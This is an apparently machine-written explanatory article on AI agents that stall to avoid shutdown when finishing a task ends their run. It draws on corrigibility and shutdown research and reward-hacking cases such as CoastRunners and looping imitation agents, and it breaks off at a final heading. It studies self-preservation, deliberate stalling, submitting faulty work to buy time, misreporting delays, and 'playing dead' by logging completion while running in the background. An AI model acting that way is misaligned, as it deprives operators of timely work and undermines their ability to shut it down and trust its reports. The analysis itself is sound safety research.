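# Avoiding task completion when completion triggers shutdown

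## What does it mean for finishing a task to trigger shutdown?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, and many agents stop running once their work is over. In completion-triggered shutdown, finishing the task, or declaring it finished, switches the agent off. This is normal for most software, but it becomes a problem when the agent gains something by continuing to run, because it then has a reason to delay finishing. AI safety research on shutdown developed around a different worry, that an agent would resist being switched off so that it could complete its task. The two problems are easy to confuse because in both the agent runs longer than its operator wants.

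Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair a fault in its payments program. The agent can read and edit files, run tests, and submit a patch. When it submits, the software that hosts it collects the patch and shuts the agent down. After forty minutes, the fault is fixed and every test passes. The agent could submit now, or it could run the tests again, read some neighbouring files, and write a new test for a case nobody asked about. An engineer reading the log would have trouble telling whether the agent was being careful or putting off submission to avoid being shut down.

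An agent here is what *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) calls an intelligent system, one that takes whichever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its internal workings. The task is the work the operator sets, in this case the repair. The goal is what the agent's actions serve, and it can be wider than the task. The agent might aim to repair this one fault, to repair as many faults as it can, or to collect as much approval as possible. Words such as "goal" and "want" need not imply an inner life. For readers who dislike such talk, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) offers a weaker version, on which the agent merely acts as if it wanted something, much as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate. Every argument about shutdown works with this weaker version.

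Shutdown is the end of the agent's run, after which it takes no more actions. Stalling means delaying or withholding completion because completion would end the run. An agent that finishes late because it is slow or has exacting standards is not stalling. The agent's continuation value is what it expects to gain, by its own goals, from continuing to run instead of shutting down. Stalling benefits the agent only when this value is greater than what it loses through the delay.

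### Done, declared done, switched off

Different parties control three events that seem to happen at once when the coding agent submits its patch: the work is done, the agent declares it done, and the host software switches the agent off. Each can happen without the others.

Most current agents are language models, which by themselves only write text. A program around the model, which Joshi (2026) calls a "harness" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, turns its replies into actions. The harness sends the model a request, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results, and repeats. The model declares when the task is finished. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the standard agent loops until the model calls a tool named "submit", as UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes a coding agent with a "purely mechanical"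 harness and a model that decides when to stop. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the loop ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting a tool.

The harness and the people who configure it control shutdown, and they can trigger it for reasons unrelated to the state of the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five conditions that should end an agent's loop: a verifier confirms that the agent has met the objective, or the agent reaches a hard cap on steps (typically 20 to 50), uses up a budget of time, money or text, stops making progress, or hits an error that no further effort can fix. Only the first of these counts as success. Joshi's own harness stops a run at about 100 steps.

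Whether the work is actually done depends largely on the agent's efforts, but the agent cannot certify that it is done. In Inspect, a separate scorer does that.

An agent can declare success while the fault remains, or finish the repair without declaring it. A step cap can also end a run with the work half done. Declaring a task complete doesn't always cause a shutdown, either. GitHub's harness sends one signal when the model marks the task complete and another when the loop ends, and the second means only that the agent is idle and ready for the next message. An agent that will receive another message has lost much less than one whose run is over for good, so an "end of run" in a software manual is not always a shutdown in the sense that matters for stalling.

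The agent's incentives also depend on which event triggers shutdown. By default, Inspect allows a single submission, right or wrong, so submitting anything ends the attempt. Under that rule, an agent that wanted to stall could finish the whole repair and not submit it. But an evaluator can also allow more attempts, such as three, and the model can then continue after a submission that the scorer marks wrong, as long as it has attempts left. The agent could then gain time by submitting two deliberately faulty patches, as well as by withholding its work. If only correct work triggers shutdown, the agent has an incentive to do worse work as well as to delay submitting it.

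Ordinary agent software sets some limits on stalling, though its designers were mainly thinking of unintentional failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a detector that stops the loop when the last three outputs or file states are identical, or when the agent's edits shrink towards nothing. That would catch an agent that kept rerunning the same tests, but it might well miss one that wrote a new test each time, and such an agent would continue until it reached the step cap. Caps can fail too. Joshi describes a fault in which one route back into the loop skips the step counter, so the agent never reaches the limit. GitHub's unattended mode instead pushes the agent to keep working. If the model stops without marking the task complete, the harness sends it a message to continue, with instructions not to declare completion while questions, errors or remaining steps are open. This is sensible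 protection against agents that give up early, but it also gives an agent with a reason to stall plenty of excuses, since almost any piece of software has an open question somewhere.

### Wanting to finish and wanting to continue

A mid-task shutdown happens before the agent has finished its task. Someone responsible for the agent decides to stop it, perhaps because the work has gone wrong or because the company needs the computer for something else. An agent that wants to finish now has a reason for shutdown resistance, which means acting to prevent, delay or get round the shutdown. In experiments on interrupted tasks, models have stated this motive explicitly. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that verified a stop request as genuine but still put it off, giving as its reason that its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

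When completing the task triggers shutdown, the same model's tendency to submit causes no problem, because it submits and the run ends. Problems arise in that setup when an agent tends to prolong the run instead.

| What the agent wants | Shutdown arrives mid-task | Finishing brings the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| To finish the task | Resists until the work is done | Finishes, declares it, and shuts down |
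| To go on running | Resists, whatever the state of the work | Stalls: leaves the work open or withholds the declaration |

An agent might resist a mid-task shutdown because it wants to finish the task or because it wants to keep running, so an observer who sees it resist learns little about why. When finishing the task triggers the shutdown, the first motive favours finishing and the second favours stalling. Whether a model resists interruption is therefore poor evidence of whether it will stall. A model that resists interruption in order to hand in its work might be the least likely to stall, and a model that stops whenever a person tells it to might still delay finishing when it controls the timing.

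The table simplifies in a few ways. An agent that wants to keep running could finish the work and then tamper with the switch instead of stalling. An agent might also care about both the repair and its own continued running, and weigh one against the other. The hardest complication for anyone reading a log is that an agent that only wants to finish can also delay. If it is 95% sure that the fault is gone, and another test might raise that to 96%, it will want to run the test. To call the delay stalling, one would need to know that the extra checking stops when submission no longer ends the run.

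### Where the worry came from

In his March 2008 lecture at a conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro used the example of a robot that plays chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so it places a very low value on any action that lets this happen and will act to prevent it. A sufficiently capable system with nearly any goal would come to protect itself as a means to that goal, even if nobody built in a fear of death.

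Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. It holds that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation, raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal "extends some way into the future" and is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still around later. If nothing the agent could do later would help, the argument gives it no reason to survive.

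Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that even where the premise holds, it is not enough to establish the conclusion. Agents may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. Survival may serve one of these goals without serving the whole set, so the argument needs to specify what the goals are and how the agent weighs them. The objection applies equally to stalling. An agent that would gain something from running for another hour may still submit the patch on time if it gives enough weight to the operator's wish to have it.

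The best-known version of the worry is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains that even a robot wholly indifferent between life and death must avoid death "if death would prevent goal achievement". In an exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, published in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell put the point as a small decision problem. The agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

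Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the agent, and the agent has a 1% chance of being switched off on the way. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99, and pressing the button is worth 1 if doing so has no downside. Pressing the button ranks higher whenever the chance of a switch-off is above zero.

But this reasoning covers only the time before the coffee is delivered. After delivery, the robot has its full reward, so it loses nothing by being switched off and has no reason to prevent it. Suppose the operator announces that delivering the coffee will switch the robot off. Delivering is still worth 1, never delivering is worth 0, and delay adds nothing, so Russell's robot delivers the coffee and shuts down. It would stall only if it had something to gain after the delivery, and in this example it doesn't.

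Omohundro's chess robot is different because its goal has no natural end. It could be entered in a match that goes to the first player with six wins, and switched off when the match is over. If the robot values every game it plays, its goal extends past the end of the match, so at five wins it has a reason to stall by drawing a game it could win.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. Corrigibility, in short, is the property of not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for the agent. Their fuller definition asks that the agent tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, that it not manipulate or deceive its programmers, that it repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and that it preserve the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds other agents. The shutdown problem is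 the same difficulty in miniature. The programmers hold a button, and they want a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes, which the agent maximises) that meets five demands:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
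5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues found no utility function that satisfied the whole list. Thornley later stated the requirements more briefly, saying that the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Completion-triggered shutdown doesn't fit these statements well, because they treat meddling with the button as separate from the agent's proper work. In the setting of Thornley's first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. The coding agent cannot leave its button alone. If it submits, it causes its own shutdown, and if it keeps working, it prevents shutdown for now. Read literally, a ban on causing shutdown would forbid the agent to do its job. A more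 sensible reading is that the agent should submit for the sake of the repair, and that the prospect of shutdown should not count for or against submitting. Thorstad's restatement drops the ban on causing shutdown for an unrelated reason, which is that it might be good for a dangerous agent to encourage its own shutdown.

*The Off-Switch Game* also applies poorly to shutdown triggered by finishing a task. In the paper's model, a robot that is unsure how good its plan is for the human can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human stops the robot only when the plan is bad, so the robot learns about the plan from the human's decision and never does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot loses this reason to keep the switch working if the switch-off is a chance event unrelated to the plan's merits. A switch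 that trips automatically on submission is equally uninformative, because it trips whether or not another hour of work would have been useful.

The two problems also differ in how capable the agent must be. Soares and colleagues expected trouble only from agents capable enough to think of disabling the shutdown code, manipulating their programmers, or building successors without a shutdown button. An agent can stall much more easily, because the harness relies on the model to declare the task finished, and the model can simply not do so. But if someone asks why the patch is late, a stalling agent must either admit the reason or invent one, and inventing one would break the rule against deceiving the programmers.

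## When does an agent gain by leaving its task unfinished?

An agent that shuts down when it finishes a task has to weigh the value of finishing against the value of leaving the task open. Suppose the coding agent has fixed the fault and can submit its patch at any step. If it submits, it receives a one-off reward B, shuts down, and receives 0 afterwards. It receives r for each step it leaves the task open. B and r measure value by the agent's own goals, so B may be small even if the repair matters a great deal to the company.

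The agent also discounts the future. Its discount factor, g, is a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step it must wait, so a higher g means a more patient agent. If the agent never submits, it collects r now, gr at the next step, g²r at the one after, and so on. The total is

r + gr + g²r + … = r/(1 − g).

An agent gains by stalling when r/(1 − g) is greater than B, where r is the reward for each step it leaves the task unfinished, g is its discount factor, and B is the reward for finishing. If B = 10 and r = 1, the two options are equal at g = 0.9. At g = 0.8, never finishing is worth 5, so the agent submits, but at g = 0.95 it is worth 20, so the agent stalls.

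The agent could also stall for a while and submit later. If it submits after n steps, it collects n payments of r and then a discounted B, which comes to

r/(1 − g) + gⁿ(B − r/(1 − g)).

As n grows, gⁿ shrinks from 1 towards 0, and the value moves steadily from B towards r/(1 − g). Any finite delay is therefore worth something between these two values, so the agent does best either to finish immediately or never to finish.

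| Discount factor | Finish now | Finish after 10 steps | Never finish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 5.5 | 5 | Finish now |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 0.95 | 10 | 14.0 | 20 | Never finish |
| 0.99 | 10 | 18.6 | 100 | Never finish |

Waiting one step gives the agent r but loses it (1 − g)B, because B arrives a step later. At g = 0.95, the agent gains 1 and loses 0.5. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits again. A deadline, an inspection or a dwindling supply of rewards would break this repetition. If r starts at 1 and falls by 10% each step, the patient agent waits for seven steps and then submits, because the eighth reward would be less than 0.5.

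An operator might try to outbid the stalling by raising B. With r = 1, the reward for finishing would have to exceed 100 at g = 0.99 and 1,000 at g = 0.999, so a sum that satisfies one agent can be far too small for a slightly more patient one. (Utility indifference, which compensates an agent for what shutdown costs it, is a more systematic attempt at the same thing.)

### What the agent could gain by running on

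The simplest source of r is a reward that the designers give at every step, such as a point for each test that passes. An agent that pursues those points has a reason to keep running tests.

The agent might instead care about later projects. If its goal is to repair as many faults as it can, r stands for the repairs it expects to make in the time ahead. The size of r depends on who would make those repairs otherwise. Bostrom points out that software agents can easily duplicate themselves exactly, so the survival of one particular copy need not matter much to their goals. If the company starts a fresh copy of the coding agent for every new fault, an agent that cares about getting faults repaired by any copy gains almost nothing by staying on, and may lose if its delay holds up the next run. For an agent that cares only about the repairs it makes itself in this run, r is still positive.

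Or the agent could value continuing to run for its own sake. Bostrom observes that people often seem to value their own survival in this way, and that artificial agents need not. Training might still produce this value by accident. Then r would be positive even if the agent had no work left to do.

An agent that values only its current task, like Russell's coffee robot, has r = 0, so it finishes whenever B is positive. If it discounts the future at all, it finishes promptly. If it is perfectly patient (g = 1), it is indifferent between submitting today and submitting in a month. That indifference is unhelpful to the company, but it isn't stalling, because the agent gains nothing from the delay.

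### Doubt about whether the task is done

Even with r = 0, an agent may keep its task open because it is unsure that the work is right. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected value than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action would add more.

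Shutdown on completion makes this doubt matter more, because the agent must do all its checking before it submits. Suppose again that the agent is 95% sure of its repair and could reach 96% with one more step of testing and fixing. Submitting now is worth 0.95B and submitting after that step is worth 0.96gB, so the extra step is worthwhile only if g is above about 0.99. If the following step would raise that 96% to 96.2%, g must be above about 0.998. An agent that discounts the future will therefore eventually submit, provided that the gains from checking keep shrinking, but one that doesn't discount and has nothing else to do may never submit.

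A natural fix is to tell the agent to finish its task with, say, 99% probability. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* argues that the agent can never be fully certain it has reached 99%, so it can start checking that instead. This regress matters much less when checking has a downside for the agent, because the agent then has a reason to stop at some level of doubt.

To tell whether an agent keeps checking its work out of doubt or to delay shutdown, researchers have to see whether the checking stops when submission no longer ends the run. The comparison is clearer if the submission is final but the agent can do other things afterwards. Allowing several attempts would weaken both motives, because a failed submission would neither end the run nor permanently spoil the work.

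### Rewards above and below zero

So far the agent has earned 0 once it is off, and this value can determine what it does. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) examined its effect on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about its environment and maximises reward, which no real computer could run. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

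"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" compares two mathematical models of an agent's death. In the first, the agent's model of the world leaves some probability that no further observation arrives. In the second, the agent enters a state that it can never leave, where its reward is always 0. The paper proves that a reward-maximising agent behaves identically in both cases. An agent can therefore act as though death were worth 0 even if nobody wrote that value into it.

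The agent's choice then depends on whether the other rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues proved two results for a version of the agent that knows its environment exactly. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns a self-preserving agent into one that seeks death. Adding a constant to every reward usually leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can change them because the value of death stays at 0.

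The fatal action in these theorems gives the agent no reward, which corresponds to B = 0 in the stopping model. Any positive r then keeps the agent running, however impatient it is. Completion-triggered shutdown is better for the operator because the agent receives B before it shuts down.

A simple way to discourage stalling is to penalise the agent for every step. With r = −1 and g = 0.95, leaving the task open forever is worth −20, so the agent would submit even if submitting earned no reward. But it would also take any quicker way to end the run. If any submission ends the run, it could hand in an empty patch. Martin and colleagues tentatively proposed death-seeking agents as a safeguard because such an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself further. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking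 in Artificial Agents*, object that it would shut itself down instead of doing useful work. That objection is much weaker if correct work is the only way to shut down, but few real systems can guarantee that.

Martin and colleagues also noticed that an agent that can safely stay where it is will never jump off a cliff, so it never gathers evidence about whether the jump would kill it and goes on believing that it might. Similarly, if an agent stalls because it wrongly expects submission to end its run, its own experience will never correct the mistake.

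### Preference and patience

Thornley proved a more general result that does not depend on rewards or discount factors. His first theorem covers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause a press, and assumes that this choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably tries to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

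The theorem rests on six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care about button-meddling as such, only about the results.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
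6. It prefers a greater chance of whatever it prefers.

In outline, the proof is that an agent looking one step ahead treats each action as a gamble on whether the button will be pressed. Since interfering with the button carries no penalty of its own, the actions differ only in how likely they make a press, and the agent picks the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

Even a tiny preference for stalling is enough to make an agent leave its task unfinished. In the stopping model, the agent's preference depends on whether B or r/(1 − g) is larger. At g = 0.9 it is indifferent, and at g = 0.901 it stalls every time. Real agents are noisier than this, but the example shows why we can't rely on an agent happening to be indifferent. Thornley's second theorem supports the same conclusion for agents whose preferences have no gaps, meaning that they either rank any two outcomes or value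 them exactly equally. He imagines an agent that prefers finding more facts to fewer and can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. That gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, so it has a preference in at least 30.

The third condition is the most open to challenge. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog with something in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it, but once told to drop it, would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes may prefer to keep running, but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to. A request can also change what the agent expects, since it suggests that carrying on would do harm.

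When finishing triggers shutdown, no one has to ask the agent to stop, so this reply has to be based on the operator's original request for the repair. In the model, an agent that cares about that request would have a larger B or a penalty for each step of delay.

Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an agent to be averse to meddling with the shutdown button. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its aversion might be too weak to outweigh a large gain from meddling. Stalling raises the same difficulty, because training that penalises an agent for sitting idle after the repair might not stop it from writing needless tests.

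His third theorem is that a patient agent, one that will accept less now for more later, will in some cases also give something up now to prevent or cause a shutdown later. If the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and a last step with no facts is worth no more to it than no step at all, then it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and find the 101. With ordinary discounting, a discount factor just under 0.5 is enough for this. At 0.95, the agent would give up as many as 95 facts.

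In the stopping model, a more patient agent gains more from stalling because it values a long run of future rewards more and discounts a delayed B less. Thornley therefore considers training impatient agents, but warns that impatience makes them less useful. This trade-off can be severe. In the forty-minute repair, if each step takes a minute and r = 1, an agent submits promptly for B = 10 only if its discount factor is below 0.9. At the start of the job, such an agent would value the reward of 10 for finishing at less than 0.15, because 0.9^40 is about 0.015. Almost any small immediate reward would draw it away from the repair.

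Thornley's remaining hope for impatient agents is that interfering with shutdown might always require them to sacrifice more than they are willing to. This is plausible when the agent would have to disable a switch or copy itself to another machine, but much less plausible when it only has to stall.

### Do most goals favour running on?

Everything above depends on r and B, and developers usually can't determine either for a trained agent. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by counting goals. They reason that if most of the goals an agent might have would favour continuing to run, the agent probably has one of those goals.

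*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, set out the basic argument. It describes a goal as a list of numbers, one for each state the agent can be in. Shuffling the numbers gives other possible goals. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually reach many, so most shuffles put the highest numbers on states that only a running agent can reach. That result applied to agents that act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing the numbers can redirect the agent's choice.

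Neither result accounts for training, which is supposed to give agents some goals and not others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start from the fact that the same training can fit several goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, training levels always had the coin at the far end, so an agent could learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

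Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly and collect a reward each time. This is the same contrast as between B and r/(1 − g).

Suppose an agent's goal gives a reward of 10 once for shutdown and 1 per step for staying in another state. With a discount factor of 0.8, shutdown is worth 10 and staying is worth 5, so the agent prefers shutdown. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and staying worth 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. Both goals give the same rewards in training, because neither state appeared there. If there are n such states to swap with, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that oppose it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour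 avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% when n is nine.

A state counts towards n only if its discounted visits add up to more than one. Take a state that the agent first reaches at the fifth step and can revisit every five steps. Its discounted visits add up to about 0.6 at g = 0.8, so it doesn't count, but to about 3.6 at g = 0.95, so it does. A more patient agent therefore has more goals that give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

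To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar must also assume, as they openly state, that training is equally likely to pick any of the goals that fit it. Thorstad argues that this is implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one and could do many bad things with it. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. If all the goals that fit training were equally likely, an agent's experience with garden snakes would not affect how it treated an albino one.

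Thorstad's companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), shows that the count also depends on how one defines the states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. With enough such states, the argument from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off, as one could object, then the number of states shouldn't have mattered in the first place.

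These objections are particularly strong for agents that shut down on completion. Thorstad allows that current training may include few requests to shut down, so an agent might respond unexpectedly when one arrives mid-task. But a coding agent whose training runs ended at submission has reached that ending many times, so Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which requires an unfamiliar shutdown state, doesn't cover it. Any goal that fits its training must also favour submitting in the situations where it learned to submit. The agent might still avoid submitting in deployments that give it new reasons to keep running, such as access to other programs it could work on, because training may not have fixed the value of those opportunities.

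*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but also limits to what the claim can predict. In many situations, no general notion of power ranks the agent's options. The claim is more likely to predict behaviour where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. A coding agent choosing between a patch and another hour of testing has no such opportunity.

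Developers who know the agent's rewards can check the stopping condition directly instead of counting goals. Gunter and colleagues studied whether the result would hold after a small change of setting. Suppose every nearly optimal way of acting leads the agent to shut down within N steps on average. They proved that in a sufficiently similar setting, ways of acting that are even closer to optimal lead to shutdown within N + 1 steps on average. The stopping model suggests why a margin matters. With B = 10 and r = 1, an agent at g = 0.8 would still finish if r rose to 1.5, but an agent at g = 0.89 would not.

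The guarantee has an exception called playing dead, in which the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can escape. A coding agent could do something similar by logging the repair as complete while it keeps running in a background process.

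## Have trained agents put off finishing because finishing ends their reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, its reward, after each one. Training then adjusts the agent to take the actions that led to a high total reward more often. Training usually runs in episodes, each of which starts afresh and ends when the agent reaches a final state or runs out of time.

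For the agent, the end of an episode works like a shutdown, because no reward can follow it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain that researchers commonly model an ending as a permanent state with zero reward, which is also how Martin and colleagues modeled death. If finishing the task ends the episode, whether training favors finishing depends on how the reward for finishing compares with everything the agent could still collect. These are B and r/(1 − g) in the stopping model. Several trained agents have left their tasks unfinished because doing so earned more reward. They needed no concept of being switched off, since training made the actions that earned more reward more frequent.

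### Boats, bicycles and a robot arm

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, though most players would take the aim to be finishing quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

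The boat earned a steady reward in the lagoon and would have earned little for crossing the finish line. It is less clear that the boat avoided finishing because finishing would end its reward, since Clark and Amodei did not test whether it would still have circled if it could have crossed the line and then returned to the lagoon. It probably would have, because crossing the line earned so little that even a short trip there was hardly worth the time.

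In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the fault with a simple example. The bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Every move earns −1, except the last one, into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move forward between positions. Riding straight to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a move back and a move forward together earn −1 + 2 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle can keep accumulating reward forever by repeating them.

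Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found a related fault in agents that learn by imitating an expert. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. A common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which grows with D and is never negative. The agent therefore receives some reward at every step and none once the episode ends, so it can score well by looping near the expert's route without completing the task.

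Their worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The agent could step back once from the second state to the first, and then follow the expert. Stepping back earns almost no reward, because the expert never does it, but it lets the agent collect the reward for moving from the first state to the second twice. If the reward is 0.3 for that move and 0.477 for the move into the goal, and g = 0.99, the direct route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The direct route would be worth more only if the reward for the first move were less than 0.01.

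The same problem occurred in a simulation of a robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block against another. People in virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. Even with 600 of them, the agent trained with the always-positive reward completely failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the effect of the ending on its own. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, they fixed the discriminator to output 0.5 at every step, so the agent earned the same reward whatever it did, as long as it kept going. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's performance. Unlike the boat, which had targets to chase, this agent learned to stay upright from the loss of future reward alone.

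### Endings that complete nothing

Falling over doesn't complete a task, though, and neither does losing at Tetris, the subject of a much-repeated story. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built a program that played old Nintendo games. It took a short recording of a person playing, identified numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, and searched for button presses that would make them rise further. It did not use reinforcement learning. At Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the next piece would have ended the game, and left the game paused.

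The program was avoiding a loss rather than putting off the end of a task, since Tetris has no task to complete. It may not even have paused to avoid losing, because pausing helped its search in other ways. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames until it found a promising sequence of moves, then unpaused and killed three monsters. Some of the numbers it was trying to raise, such as the position in the background music, probably kept rising during a pause.

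Pardo and colleagues saw something similar when one version of their Hopper agent, trained without discounting, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive. This fits the stopping model's result that more patient agents gain more from continuing. Again, though, the ending the agent avoided was a failure.

### Repairing the reward

The bicycle's added rewards are an example of reward shaping, in which designers pay an agent for progress so that it learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping faults to added rewards that lack a particular form. In their repair, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it. For a move from s to s′, the added reward is

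F = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the bicycle's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, again with no discounting. A move forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going back and forward again earns a total of −2, the same as before the designer added any guidance, so the agent no longer gains reward by looping.

The general result follows because the added rewards cancel along the way. Over a run of n steps they sum to

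gⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start).

If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(start) is left, and taking a longer route doesn't change it. An agent that discounts the future and never finishes gets the same amount, because gⁿ shrinks to zero. The shaping therefore doesn't change which ways of acting are best.

This protects an agent from a designer's added rewards, but not from a task reward that already favours continuing. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat race as an example of shaping that lacks the safe form. In CoastRunners, however, the targets were the game's own scoring system. Turning them into potentials would have removed the net reward from circling, but someone would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

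Kostrikov and colleagues instead changed the value of the ending. They added a specially marked state to the end of each demonstration so that the discriminator could learn whether the expert tended to reach it. When an agent finishes, the training program gives it the learned reward for that state, as if the agent stayed there forever. If that reward is *a* at each step and the discount factor is *g*, the total is *ga*/(1 − *g*).

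In the stopping model, the agent with B = 10, r = 1 and g = 0.95 stalled because never finishing was worth 20 and finishing was worth only 10. If the finished state also pays 1 per step, finishing is worth 10 + 19 = 29. In the robot-arm tasks, the repaired method quickly learned from human demonstrations that the earlier method had failed to learn from. It also helped with the opposite problem, in which negative rewards teach an agent to end its episode early. But it needs demonstrations in which somebody finishes the task.

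Pardo and colleagues studied time limits, which designers often impose only so that an agent can restart and gather varied experience. Many training methods estimate a state's value as the reward just received plus g times the estimated value of the next state. At a true ending nothing follows, so only the reward counts. Suppose a walking agent earns 1 per step and g = 0.99, which makes steady walking worth about 100. If the time limit stops the episode while the agent is walking well, and the training program treats that as a true ending, it estimates the value as 1. Pardo and colleagues instead add the estimated future value whenever only the time limit ended the episode, which gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

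With this rule, an agent trained on Hopper episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change, particularly for two simulated bodies that often reached the time limit. By contrast, Pardo and colleagues' time-aware Hopper could observe how much time was left and had no reward to gain after the limit. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining distance from a leap that would have ended in a fall.

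Their rule resembles utility indifference because it credits the agent with the future reward that the cut-off takes away. Pardo and colleagues apply it only to endings that are not part of the environment, such as a time limit that exists just for training. Reaching a goal still counts as a true ending, so a coding agent with a large enough reward per step would still learn to stall. However, training would no longer teach it that running out of time makes its work worthless.

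### Language models paid by the step

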